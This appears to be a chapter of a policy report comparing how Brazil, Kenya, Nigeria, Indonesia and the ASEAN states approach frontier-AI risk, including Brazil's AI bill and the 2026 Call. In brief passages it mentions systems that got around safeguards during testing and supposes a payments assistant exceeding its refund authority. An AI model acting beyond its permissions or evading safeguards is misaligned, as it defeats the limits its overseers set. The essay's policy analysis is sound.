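India took over the BRICS presidency in 2026. The cooperation Chen (2026) describes in *Beyond the AI race* consists of practical projects. Seven countries, including Ethiopia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, use customised versions of a Chinese weather-warning system, and more than 40 others use related services online. An Indian company's software that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis has reached more than 60 countries. These projects are the work of companies and agencies, not decisions by BRICS leaders, and Pakistan and Sri Lanka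 are not members. Chen argues that the most powerful systems may not be the answer to poorer countries' problems. A government that shares this view would see rules for frontier models as a concern for others.

### What Brazil's AI bill asks of powerful models

Brazil's legislation comes closer to the frontier-risk agenda than its diplomacy does. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced bill PL 2338/2023, and the Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. The bill sorts AI systems into risk levels according to their effect on human life and fundamental rights, and sets different rules for each level (Brasil de Fato, 2024).

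The Senate's text also sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. It defines systemic risk as the possible harmful effects of a general-purpose or generative system that have a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. The developer must first assess whether its system carries such a risk. If it does, before putting the system on the market, the developer must document the tests it ran to find and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, record the risks it could not remove, and publish a summary of the training data.

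Brazil's definition is based on harm to rights, while California's is based on deaths, injuries and property damage. A model that helped someone make a pathogen should fall under Brazil's definition because it threatens the right to life, but so might a model that discriminated against job applicants on a large scale. The definition does not mention biological weapons or loss of human control. A developer that tested carefully for bias but barely at all for biological risks could argue that it had met the duty, and the regulator would have to decide whether the biological risk was "reasonably foreseeable".

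Even so, the bill would make Brazil one of the few developing countries with legal duties aimed at such models. It would also do roughly what the Seoul ministers intended for frontier models used in their countries, although Brazil did not sign their statement. Brazil has leverage because a foreign developer would be reluctant to leave a market of more than 200 million people.

The bill's history suggests that concern about catastrophic risk did not drive it. A Senate report published by the legal news site Migalhas describes the bills that senators considered alongside it. One set penalties for using AI to alter a person's image or voice, and another dealt with AI tools for doctors, lawyers and judges. SEESP, an engineers' union in São Paulo, writes that the version finalised in November 2024 refined the provisions on workers' rights, risk mitigation and innovation. A commentary in Brasil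 de Fato accused Lula's government of helping to dismantle the proposal in the negotiations over that version, days after he had spoken about AI's risks at the G20. If the accusation is right, the government was less keen on regulation at home than abroad.

The bill has moved slowly since. The Senate sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in March 2025, according to the official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023). Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counts 12 public hearings there between May and September of that year. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because deputies were still drafting their text and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month later, Startupi reported in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará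 no limbo legal* (2026) that Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections.

The bill therefore imposed no duties on companies during the campaign, although Startupi notes that they faced strict and immediate demands from the Superior Electoral Court. Brazil had rules on AI in elections before it had rules on AI with systemic risk, an order that matches the dangers Lula talks about most. The bill's provisions on general-purpose models could still change because the Chamber has been writing its own version.

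### Rejecting the agenda or disputing who runs it

One can read this record as a rejection of the frontier-risk agenda. Brazil did not join the Seoul statement and was not among the 22 signatories of the September 2026 Call at its launch. Lula talks about oligarchs, data and disinformation far more readily than about biological weapons. The BRICS statement that his government guided favours open models, which many advocates of frontier controls consider hazardous.

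The other reading is that Brazil accepts the risk but disputes who should govern it. Brazil signed the Bletchley Declaration and nominated an adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*. Lula has spoken of mitigating AI's risks at the G20 and the UN, and the Senate included systemic risk in its AI bill. Lula also wants more rules than exist now, unlike Argentina's president, Javier Milei. Jahangir and Hendrix record that Milei promised the UN in September 2026 not to regulate AI pre-emptively, and warned against giving some people the power to limit what others create.

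The Call addresses its proposal for a new institution to UN member states, which partly meets Brazil's position on the choice of forum. If the forum were Brazil's only objection, it would have had good reason to sign. Türkiye signed, and its president asked the General Assembly for a UN convention on AI the same week, evidently seeing no conflict between the two. BRICS membership did not prevent countries from signing either, since South Africa and the United Arab Emirates both did.

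Lula would more likely object that the 22 leaders' text leaves out the market power of the companies that build the models. From his point of view, a testing regime could even strengthen those companies if only the largest could afford to comply.

More ordinary reasons could also explain why Lula did not sign at the launch. He was two weeks from an election, and the organisers may not have pressed him for a signature. No leader from Latin America or the Caribbean was on the launch list, which makes it harder to infer a specifically Brazilian refusal. The President of Finland left the text open for other leaders to endorse, so Brazil could still join later.

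The second reading fits the evidence better, but it overstates how far Brazil accepts the catastrophic-risk agenda. Brazil's government accepts that AI is risky, but apart from its signature of the Bletchley Declaration, little in its record shows that it sees an urgent risk of frontier models helping to cause mass death or escaping human control. Brazil therefore disputes both who should govern AI and which dangers should come first. The final wording of PL 2338 will be better evidence of its priorities than another speech. If the deputies keep the duties on systemic risk, a Brazilian regulator will have to decide which dangers developers must test for, and whether those include a model helping someone make a pathogen.

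## Kenya and Nigeria: support for frontier controls and resistance to a risk-first approach

Unlike Brazil, Kenya signed the Call, and President William Ruto was among the 22 signatories at its launch on 21 September 2026. Three days later Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the UN General Assembly: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." The two governments had signed the same texts at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, and their domestic policies are much closer than these responses suggest. Both mainly want to put AI to use, and both have turned to American companies for help.

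### Kenya's technology envoy and his partners

Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, conducts much of Kenya's AI diplomacy. He sat on the advisory body on AI that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023. He also represented Kenya when it became the only African member of an international network of AI safety institutes, as reported in Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. An envoy who deals only with technology can follow a subject from one meeting to the next and get to know the officials who draft the texts.

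At the UN, Kenya has treated AI partly as an environmental issue. In December 2025 it led governments at the UN Environment Assembly to adopt the first global resolution linking AI governance with environmental sustainability, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. The newspaper also credits Kenya with steering the Global Digital Compact talks alongside Sweden, but Sweden's partner was Zambia.

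Kenya has also taken on partners with quite different views of AI. TechArena (2026) describes a February 2026 partnership with India, which brings experience of very large digital public services, and Italy, which brings industrial partners and a development-focused AI hub. In May, Kenya hosted a summit between France and African states. Techweez (2026) reports that the resulting declaration promised Africa a "third path" that depends on neither American nor Chinese technology.

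On 17 September 2026 Thigo said that Kenya was working with other countries on a declaration about AI safety. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) names Australia and the United Kingdom among them, and says the subject gained momentum after Ruto and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, discussed protecting children. Thigo may have meant the Call, which appeared four days later. Australia's prime minister signed it, but no British leader did at the launch, and the text does not mention children. If Thigo did mean the Call, he was presenting it to Kenyans as a matter of child protection, a more familiar worry.

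Kenya also signed an agreement with Anthropic in New York on 22 September (Capital FM, *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation*, 2026). The agreement covers skills, research, safety and public-sector uses (Nyambura, *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*). Thigo had met the company's leaders in California in July, during a push for partnerships meant to improve public services and strengthen local innovation (Lusige, *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*, 2026). Within two days, Kenya had both backed controls on frontier models and made a deal with a company that builds them. The two moves are compatible, since a government that plans to run public services on such models has good reason to want them tested first.

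Ruto seems to have said little in New York about why he signed. allAfrica's *Ruto Warns UN Double Standards Are Eroding Trust in Global Order* (2026) covers his General Assembly speech at length, including his criticism of the Security Council and of the interest developing countries pay on their debts, but reports no remarks on AI. Jahangir and Hendrix, who collected statements on the subject that week from governments outside the leading AI powers, quote no Kenyan speech.

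Ruto's signature on the Call is still better evidence of a policy than Kenya's signature at Bletchley, because it carried some diplomatic risk. The Call proposes exploring an international institution, but the United States opposes global governance of AI. At the time, Ruto was discussing trade, security and uses of AI with the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, according to allAfrica's *Ruto, Rubio Discuss Trade, Ai and Regional Security During New York Talks* (2026).

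Kenya could also hope for a technology agreement with the United States. By June 2026, Washington had signed non-binding agreements called Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden (Carnegie Endowment 2026). In *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, Munga (2026) argues for adding Kenya. Ruto either thought the Call important enough to risk some annoyance in Washington or judged that nobody there would mind. The second explanation is quite possible, because the Call puts no duty on American officials.

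### What Kenyan officials mean by safety

When Thigo speaks to Kenyans, he describes other dangers. In August 2026 he named three main concerns for the country: human agency, child safety and exclusion. allAfrica's *Government Warns Against 'Outsourcing Our Brains' to AI* (2026) quotes him as calling the first "the number one risk", by which he meant that people are letting machines do their thinking. This differs from the loss of control that the *International AI Safety Report* describes, because Thigo is worried about users becoming dependent, which could happen even with a perfectly obedient chatbot.

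Kenya's national AI strategy, launched in March 2025 and running until 2030, is mainly a plan for building an AI sector. Its three pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation, with governance and ethics among the supporting conditions. None of the pillars is about severe risk. Diarra (2026), in *Kenya AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet*, reports that the strategy is unfunded and that neither of the two AI cooperation papers Kenya obtained in New York in September came with funds.

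Kimaiyo's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* reports that the country was also moving towards an AI policy in September 2026. A policy would be the natural place to turn Ruto's signature into instructions for officials, such as which agency receives reports of serious incidents, or what evidence of testing a ministry must see before it buys a system built on a frontier model. Until the government settles these questions, Kenya's support for frontier controls consists mostly of what its president and envoy do abroad.

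### The Nigerian statement

Shettima was delivering a statement on behalf of President Bola Tinubu. In the text published by Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), the line about paranoia opens the first of two short paragraphs on AI, between passages on climate change and debt.

Shettima went on to compare AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. People can likewise use AI to wage war or to improve health, schools and farming, he said. He attributed much of the anxiety about AI to "the distrust we have allowed to grow among us". He then listed Nigeria's investments in broadband, research and technology companies, and invited the world to work with young Nigerians to direct AI towards "humanity's advancement rather than its destruction".

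Jahangir and Hendrix summarise this as pushing back against what they call a "risk-first approach". In the two paragraphs, Tinubu does not mention frontier models, testing, regulation or the Call, so it is hard to tell whether he objects to particular proposals or only to a fearful tone. He also accepts that AI could be destructive. Their summary fairly describes the mood of the passage, but it makes the statement sound more like a position on regulation than it is.

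The comparison with a knife works well for ordinary misuse, because a fraudster and a clinic may use the same model and a ban would hurt the clinic. It works badly for catastrophic risk. One person with a knife can kill only a few people, so a society can wait and punish the attacker afterwards, but it cannot safely wait to see whether somebody releases an engineered disease. A knife also does nothing unless someone picks it up, whereas the leaders who signed the Call were worried partly about systems that had got around safeguards during testing. Better judgement by users would not fully solve that problem.

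Nigeria is less hostile to international rules in the rest of the statement. It rejects "the false choice between development and climate action", keeps to the Paris Agreement and aims for net-zero emissions by 2060. In return it wants finance, technology and recognition that Africa produced little of the pollution. It also says that no nation can fully protect itself against dangers from abroad, and lists cyberattacks among the threats that exploit gaps between national responses.

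Nigeria could apply the same reasoning to AI, supporting tests and shared warnings in exchange for computing power, skills and a say in the rules. The passage on AI neither proposes nor rules out such a bargain. Tinubu's speechwriters treated climate as a shared danger but AI as a matter of trust, possibly because Nigeria already suffers from climate change, while the worst dangers of AI are still forecasts.

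### Nigeria's strategy and its unfinished law

Bosun Tijani, the minister responsible for AI, represented Nigeria at Bletchley. He co-founded a hub for technology start-ups in Lagos before joining the government, and much of his work in office has been about building the sector. His ministry first published the national AI strategy as a draft in August 2024. Three of its five pillars cover infrastructure, the AI industry and wider adoption, and the other two cover responsible development and governance. Like Shettima's speech, the strategy is therefore not "risk-first", but it does treat managing risk as the state's job.

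In June 2026 Tijani launched his vision for a National AI Trust. *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that he described the trust as the first institution of its kind in the world. The plan is at an early stage and gives little indication of how Nigeria would respond to a dangerous model.

Nigeria has moved faster on using AI. In May 2026 the federal government introduced GovGuide Nigeria, a voice and text assistant that helps people find public services in languages including English, Hausa and Igbo. Publica AI built it with Tijani's ministry, the national AI research centre and Meta, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026). In the article, Glory Chidera Madueke warns that parts of the technology may be in place before Nigeria has the policies to regulate it.

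The Nigerian government plans to legislate. In January 2026 an organisation of Nigerians abroad praised its move towards a comprehensive legal framework for AI (Quick News Africa, *NiDO-Worldwide hails FG’s move to establish comprehensive AI legal framework*, 2026). Five months later the country still had no binding law specifically on AI, according to Godwin Agaba Ochube, who argues for one in allAfrica's *Ambition Without Architecture* (2026). He writes that the Data Protection Act of 2023 regulates the handling of personal data but largely leaves out what an AI system does with it, such as profiling people or treating some groups unfairly. Nigeria's deposit insurer has called biased algorithms a material risk to financial stability.

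Ochube and Madueke both think the government is doing too little, but they are asking for protection against faulty or unfair decisions. If they are typical of Nigerian critics, the government faces pressure at home to regulate AI but very little to regulate frontier models in particular. A law that met their demands might require a bank to explain why its software refused a loan, without requiring developers such as Meta to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

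### A difference in policy or in emphasis

The two governments differ mostly in emphasis on the use of AI at home. Both have a strategy centred on growth and an American partner for work on public services, and both still have rules to write. They also have the same complaint about global institutions. Nigeria demanded at least two permanent African seats on the Security Council in Tinubu's statement in New York that week, with veto power for as long as the veto exists. Kenya backs the same demand, and Ruto described Africa's position as "permanently discussed but permanently excluded".

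For now, Kenya and Nigeria differ in their policies on frontier models. Kenya has formally asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and work towards an international institution, while Nigeria has not.

The difference could grow or disappear. If Nigerian negotiators keep to the argument about the knife, they will want governments to regulate the people and organisations that use AI, not the models themselves. They would then oppose a central part of the Call, which concerns what companies must do before releasing a model. But Nigeria has published no objection to testing, and the Call is still open for other leaders to sign. Nigeria's vote on any proposed UN institution with powers over frontier models would be better evidence of its position than one phrase in a speech.

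### What could explain it

Diplomatic contacts are the most likely explanation. By September 2026 Thigo had spent years in meetings on AI safety and was already working with Australia on a declaration. A government with such contacts hears about a text early, can comment on it and has colleagues who expect an answer. Nigeria may have seen the Call late or not at all before its launch. Neither government has described how the signatures came about, so this is an inference.

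Kenya's position came from a president whose own envoy follows the subject, while Nigeria's came from a presidential statement that also covered war, climate, debt and trade, which the vice-president read out. Tijani's ministry knows the details of AI policy, but a memorable line is more useful than detail in a speech of that kind. The word "paranoia" may therefore reflect what the president's office thought would appeal to the audience, rather than the considered view of the officials who would negotiate a text.

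Both countries hope for investment, so that hope does not by itself explain why their positions differ, though it may have pushed the two governments in different directions. Kenya was courting Anthropic, a company that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, so support for testing was unlikely to hurt its chances. The Nigerian statement was addressed to potential partners for the country's young entrepreneurs, and a speech about catastrophe would have been a poor fit for that audience.

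Local research may also have helped in Kenya. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers and studies severe risks from AI. Its founder, Cecil Abungu, was lead author on the 2024 CIGI paper on highly capable AI, and Ruto's signature is the kind of step that paper recommends. This does not show that the programme influenced Ruto, and the dangers Thigo emphasises in public are not the ones ILINA mainly studies. But once officials have decided to take part, a group like ILINA makes it easier for them to find local people who understand the subject.

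### The African Union strategy and the Kigali declaration

Africa's two main AI texts contain no firm position on catastrophic risk, so neither government was departing from one. The Continental AI Strategy, which African Union ministers endorsed in July 2024, has five areas of focus: using AI's benefits, building capabilities, reducing risks, encouraging investment and cooperating across borders. None of its four categories of risk is specific to frontier models. An official could place a catastrophic failure under system-level risks, but the strategy contains no instruction to look for one.

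The Africa Declaration on AI, which African governments adopted in Kigali in April 2025, focuses more openly on growth. It proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa and a continental AI council. Wiaterek and colleagues call its outlook techno-optimist and note that it gives little attention to systemic risk. Munga likewise says both texts treat AI as a tool for social and economic development.

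Nigeria's statement is close to this shared position. Kenya went beyond it by signing the Call, as did South Africa, the only other African state whose leader signed at the launch. South Africa's foreign minister told the General Assembly that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" for AI. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo spoke mainly about access, warning that the digital divide must not become "an intelligence divide", according to Jahangir and Hendrix. African governments can therefore cite the same continental strategy and still disagree about whether to ask for controls on frontier models.

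### A wider meaning of safety

The fullest attempt to write an African position on AI safety came from researchers. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) argues that African views have had little influence on the global debate, and that a purely technical idea of safety could miss the social and economic harms to which African countries are most exposed. Abungu is one of its 25 authors.

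The paper defines AI safety as concerned with significant threats from AI to the security of "both humanity and the environment". This definition covers surveillance, manipulated elections, lost jobs, dependence on foreign companies and the environmental cost of computing. It also covers catastrophe, since the paper says the risks of frontier models are universal even if their effects will be unequal. The paper follows the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* in sorting risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic risks. The international experts narrowed the scope of the report's next edition, while the African researchers were broadening theirs.

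Many of their examples are harms that have already happened. During Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories that worsened ethnic tension. In Ethiopia, deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech did the same during the war in Tigray. A supposed youth organisation in Ghana used ChatGPT to write comments about a presidential election until OpenAI banned its accounts. These harms are easier to document than a future loss of control, so it is easier to persuade a finance ministry to pay for the work.

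The paper also counts African governments among possible sources of danger. It reports fears that the authorities in Zimbabwe will use facial recognition to watch critics, and concerns in Uganda, where police say such cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. It cites the Nigerian government's 2022 request that Twitter give officials access to delete posts. Some governments may find this agenda less attractive than the Call because it would require them to accept limits on their own use of AI, whereas they can endorse tests of American models without changing anything they do.

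Under the wider definition, a small institute responsible for elections, jobs, languages and the climate might never get to biological weapons or loss of control, and a government could describe nearly any digital programme as work on AI safety. The researchers would probably reply that an institute limited to frontier models would not get African funding or public support. Both concerns are reasonable, and an institute could address them by setting aside a fixed part of its budget for severe risks.

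Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the states they assessed had any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. They propose five steps:

- a policy approach that puts first the human rights of the people most exposed to AI's social and economic harms
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
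- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security

The language tests would add the most to what others already do, because African testers are well placed to find gaps in safeguards that work in English. They would also serve both meanings of safety, because they could show whether a model working in Hausa gives poor medical advice and whether it refuses a dangerous request.

No African government appears to have adopted the plan, although some later projects resemble parts of it. In October 2026, Eswatini launched an AI standards centre to strengthen consumer protection and make African businesses less dependent on outside assessments (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). In the same month, Njaaga reported on a new African council that will advise governments on local languages, data ownership and risks to democracy (*Who gets a say as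 Africa races to write AI rules?*). Neither project is known to have come out of the 2025 paper.

Kenya is the government most likely to adopt more of the plan. Its membership in the network of safety institutes gives it contacts that an African institute would need, and Thigo already wants the country to lead on AI safety in Africa. His focus on children is closer to the researchers' broad definition of safety than to the Call his president signed.

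## Indonesia and the AI guides of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations

Indonesia signed the main texts at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, but unlike its neighbour Singapore, it was not among the 22 signatories of the September 2026 Call at its launch. Both countries belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose voluntary AI guides leave frontier risk for later. The guides made it easy for Indonesia to set frontier risk aside, although Singapore worked on it under the same guides.

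### Why ASEAN's AI texts are voluntary

ASEAN's charter, in force since 2008, bases decisions on consultation and consensus, so a single government can usually block a text. It also commits members to stay out of one another's internal affairs. The members range from Singapore, one of the world's richest countries, to Laos and Myanmar, which is in a civil war. An AI rule that all of them accept is likely to be one that the least prepared can meet, and ASEAN has no regulator to enforce a stricter one.

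The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* similarly attributes the guide's light-touch approach to differences in members' digital readiness and institutions. It also credits the region's policymakers with a "pragmatic as opposed to fear-based view of AI". The council represents American companies that sell technology in Southeast Asia, so it has reason to welcome this approach.

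ASEAN can still reach binding agreements by consensus. On 14 November 2026 its economic ministers signed a regional agreement to ease online trade across borders (Silvestre (2026), in *Asean signs digital economy pact as PH pushes responsible AI adoption*). In a speech in Shanghai that July, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, had described it as legally binding (Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). Members accepted obligations where they expected more trade in return. They would probably see less to gain from binding rules on frontier models, which foreign companies build and most ASEAN governments cannot test.

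Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) argues that ASEAN members should adopt a common AI regulation because it would give them collective leverage against cross-border misuse. The argument is strongest for the smaller members, since a foreign developer could ignore a demand from Laos far more easily than one from a market of nearly 700 million people.

### The 2024 guide

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the first regional guide in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. In its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, ASEAN (2024) advises companies and other organisations on "traditional" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or predicts whether a borrower will repay. It sets out seven principles:

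- transparency and explainability
- fairness and equity
- security and safety
- human-centricity
- privacy and data governance
- accountability and integrity
- robustness and reliability

Okolo and Raji count ASEAN's frameworks among the signs of a shift towards more local approaches to AI governance, but the principles themselves are not especially local. The drafters consulted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the European Union's guidelines, and they cite Singapore's model framework and the OECD's principles as earlier examples.

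The guide centres on a risk assessment, in which a company works out how much harm its system could do and then decides how closely people must supervise it. With a "human in the loop", the system only recommends and a person decides. With a "human over the loop", the system acts while a person watches and can step in. With a "human out of the loop", the system acts alone. For example, a shop could let software suggest products without supervision, while a hospital would want a doctor to approve a diagnosis.

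This method works for harms that arise from a particular use. It is poorly suited to a model that can do thousands of things, some of which its developer has not discovered, because the company assesses only the use it has in mind. The guide mainly leaves generative AI to a later edition, but it lists six risks, none of them catastrophic: mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, loss of privacy, and bias.

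### What the 2025 guide says about catastrophe

The later edition, the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* (ASEAN, 2025), came out in January 2025, eight months after Indonesia and other governments had described severe risks in some detail at Seoul. It still focuses on the same six risks and adds one page headed "Frontier and Systemic Risks for Future Consideration".

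That page covers most of the frontier-risk agenda's concerns, including AI help with biological and other weapons, more effective cyberattacks, systems that escape human constraint, and systems that improve themselves and pursue goals harmful to people. It also reports a broad consensus that the technology of the time could not become fully independent of human control, and a continuing dispute over whether and when later systems might. This was a fair summary of expert opinion in early 2025. The page also lists job losses, privacy, and energy and water use as long-term "systemic" risks.

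The guide postpones the subject because, according to its summary, frontier and systemic risks arise from very advanced models and are "not widespread in ASEAN at this time". That would justify postponing rules on a product few people use, but it is a poor reason to postpone work on biological weapons or cyberattacks, which can hurt a country with little AI of its own.

The guide mentions frontier risk again in its advice on security, where it gives phishing messages and AI-written code as examples. An official who read only that passage would think "frontier risk" meant more sophisticated online crime.

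The recommendations that follow are for policymakers at the ASEAN level and explicitly not for national governments, so they set out no action for an Indonesian minister to take. They suggest that ASEAN explore common terms for reporting incidents, regional tests in local languages, and exchanges of safety research among members' AI safety institutes.

The Indonesian press presented the guide as being about familiar harms. The Jakarta Post's report, *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (Juwita, 2025), opens with the six risks carried over from 2024.

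### An Indonesian company and a foreign frontier model

ASEAN writes in the expanded guide that evaluating a model at the point of deployment is "particularly useful" when the model comes from a third party, which bears directly on most Indonesian businesses. For example, a payments company in Jakarta might want to offer its customers an assistant that runs on an American frontier model, answers questions in Indonesian and Javanese, and can refund small payments.

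The company would start with the 2024 guide, whose recommendations also apply to generative AI unless the newer text states otherwise. As the "deployer", it would put a group of senior staff in charge and carry out the risk assessment. It might let the assistant explain fees without supervision, have an employee monitor refunds, and require a person to approve any decision to freeze an account. It would tell customers they were dealing with AI.

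The company would next test the model on standard benchmarks and then attack it, for example by trying to persuade it in Javanese to refund a payment that nobody had made. If the assistant draws its answers from company documents, staff would check that the answers match them. Project Moonshot, a free toolkit from a Singaporean foundation, automates some of this work. After launch, the company would filter the model's inputs and outputs and keep monitoring it.

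It would also need information from the American developer. ASEAN's expanded guide compares this information to a food label, but accepts that developers may protect proprietary information. A mid-sized Indonesian customer has little power to insist on disclosure. The guide only suggests that ASEAN look into common rules on what developers should disclose.

If the assistant leaked personal data, Indonesia's 2022 data protection law would require the company to notify those affected and the authorities within three days. But if the assistant started making refunds beyond its authority, the company would have no ASEAN body to report to. In January 2025, ASEAN was still proposing that its members agree on a definition of "incident".

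The company would not check at any point in this process whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. This is mostly reasonable, because the company cannot inspect the model's weights, and blocking such questions in a payments app would not stop anyone from asking another chatbot. The developer, its government or an independent evaluator with proper access has to run those tests. ASEAN supports third-party testing in the guide, but notes that reliable methods are still in development and that the region needs enough independent testers.

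The company's own tests could still produce evidence about frontier risk. An assistant that finds a way around its refund limit is a small example of a system acting outside its permissions, one of the concerns behind the Call. If Indonesian companies had somewhere to report such cases, a regulator would learn something about the underlying models from hundreds of these reports.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

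That place could be the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI SAFE. ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration creating it at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025) lists ten countries as covered, including Indonesia but not Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN at the same summit.

CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* summarises the Network's mandate, which is to share knowledge, coordinate research, guide policy and support the ASEAN officials who already work on AI. The Network is voluntary and must respect national sovereignty. ASEAN leaders left its funding and working methods to their digital ministers, and asked Malaysia, which had proposed the Network, to prepare a plan.

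The ASEAN AI Safety Network has been slow to start. The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network* reported that an office was expected to open in Kuala Lumpur in early 2026. In January the ministers endorsed the declaration, and Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, confirmed that the secretariat would be in the city, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). But in July Kao said in Shanghai that the Network "will be formally established within this year". He mentioned no budget, staff or test results.

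Outside help may come from Japan. On 17 November 2026 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ASEAN's leaders in Manila that Japan and ASEAN had started a partnership on AI safety and security. Sputnik Việt Nam's *ASEAN* (2026), from the Vietnamese service of a Russian state outlet, reports that the partnership is meant to respond to new dangers from AI's rapid development. That description could cover frontier models. The partnership was one part of a wide economic package that, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026), also included agreements on energy and critical minerals.

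So far, "safety" in the Network's title mostly means protection from online harm, along with help for governments that lack technical staff. The risks in CADE's summary of the declaration are misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven capacity among members. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a Malaysian government release, calls the Network one of the country's "Priority Economic Deliverables", which would be an unusual label for a body focused on catastrophic risk. The two guides place more emphasis on product reliability, and "safety" in them largely means that a developer or deployer reduces risks to a level it considers acceptable.

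Kao came closer to the frontier-risk agenda when he spoke of a shared consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". Taken literally, that aim would be more radical than anything in the September 2026 Call, since companies are openly trying to build systems that surpass people. He did not propose a way to achieve it, and the next initiative he described was a declaration on helping small businesses use AI.

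The emphasis on fraud makes sense locally because criminal groups in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos hold trafficked workers in compounds and force them to run online scams. *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits* (Silvestre, 2026) reports that ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration at the November summit against the fraudulent job offers that lure people to the compounds. A network that helped police detect AI-generated voices and faces would deal with a crime the region already suffers from. To give useful advice about biological weapons, it would need different staff and access to unreleased models.

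### Indonesia's own policy

Indonesia published its national AI strategy in 2020, well before the summits. The strategy runs to 2045 and concentrates on ethics, skills, infrastructure and data, and industrial research. In December 2023, the month after the Bletchley summit, the communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics. It asked companies to follow principles such as inclusion, transparency and data protection, but created no penalties.

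In August 2025 the ministry, by then renamed the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, published a draft national AI roadmap for comment. The roadmap is mainly a plan for building an industry. It proposes a state-backed "sovereign AI fund" and sets a goal of training 100,000 people a year in AI skills. The government also drafted two presidential regulations, one to adopt the roadmap and one on AI ethics. At the end of 2025 both still needed President Prabowo Subianto's signature, which officials expected early in 2026. Their later status is uncertain.

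Even once signed, a presidential regulation has limited force, because it ranks below an act of parliament in Indonesian law and cannot create criminal penalties. The president mainly uses it to direct ministries, each of which then writes rules for its own sector. Indonesia would probably need an act of parliament to require foreign developers to test for catastrophic risk and to impose serious penalties on those that don't.

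Indonesian officials often speak of AI sovereignty, which in practice has meant adapting foreign technology. Sahabat-AI, a family of Indonesian-language models launched in 2024 by the telecoms company Indosat and the technology group GoTo, builds on open-weight models from Google and Meta and on work by Singapore's national AI programme. GoTo owns Gojek, the ride-hailing service that ASEAN's 2024 guide presents as an example for other companies. Because Indonesia's pursuit of AI sovereignty relies on open-weight models, its government has reason to be wary of controls on their release.

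Indonesia's diplomacy also favours access. In January 2025 it became the first Southeast Asian country to be a full member of BRICS, and it backed the group's call that year for open-source development and a central role for the UN. It was also seeking to join the OECD. This fits its long-standing policy of working with every bloc without committing exclusively to any.

Indonesia's government is willing to act against a frontier model when the harm is visible. In January 2026 it temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Malaysia did the same a day later. Indonesia already had powers over harmful online content, so it didn't need ASEAN's agreement, a new law or an international institution, and the victims were easy to identify. It has no comparable procedure for a model that scores high enough on a test of biological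 knowledge to raise safety concerns.

### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed the Call at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland, but no other ASEAN leader did. Singapore was also the only ASEAN member to join the leaders' declaration at Seoul. Its cybersecurity agency has published guidelines on securing AI systems, and its researchers helped produce an international agreement on priorities for AI safety research. Digital Watch reports that in February 2026 Singapore was preparing a second edition.

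Singapore was also closely involved in the ASEAN guides. The ministers endorsed the first one there, and several examples in both come from Singaporean agencies. *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page on the website of Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists the United States, China, the EU, Microsoft and Google as partners of the regional working group behind the guides. Singapore therefore supports voluntary guidance for the region and stronger controls for the world's most powerful models, and sees no contradiction between them.

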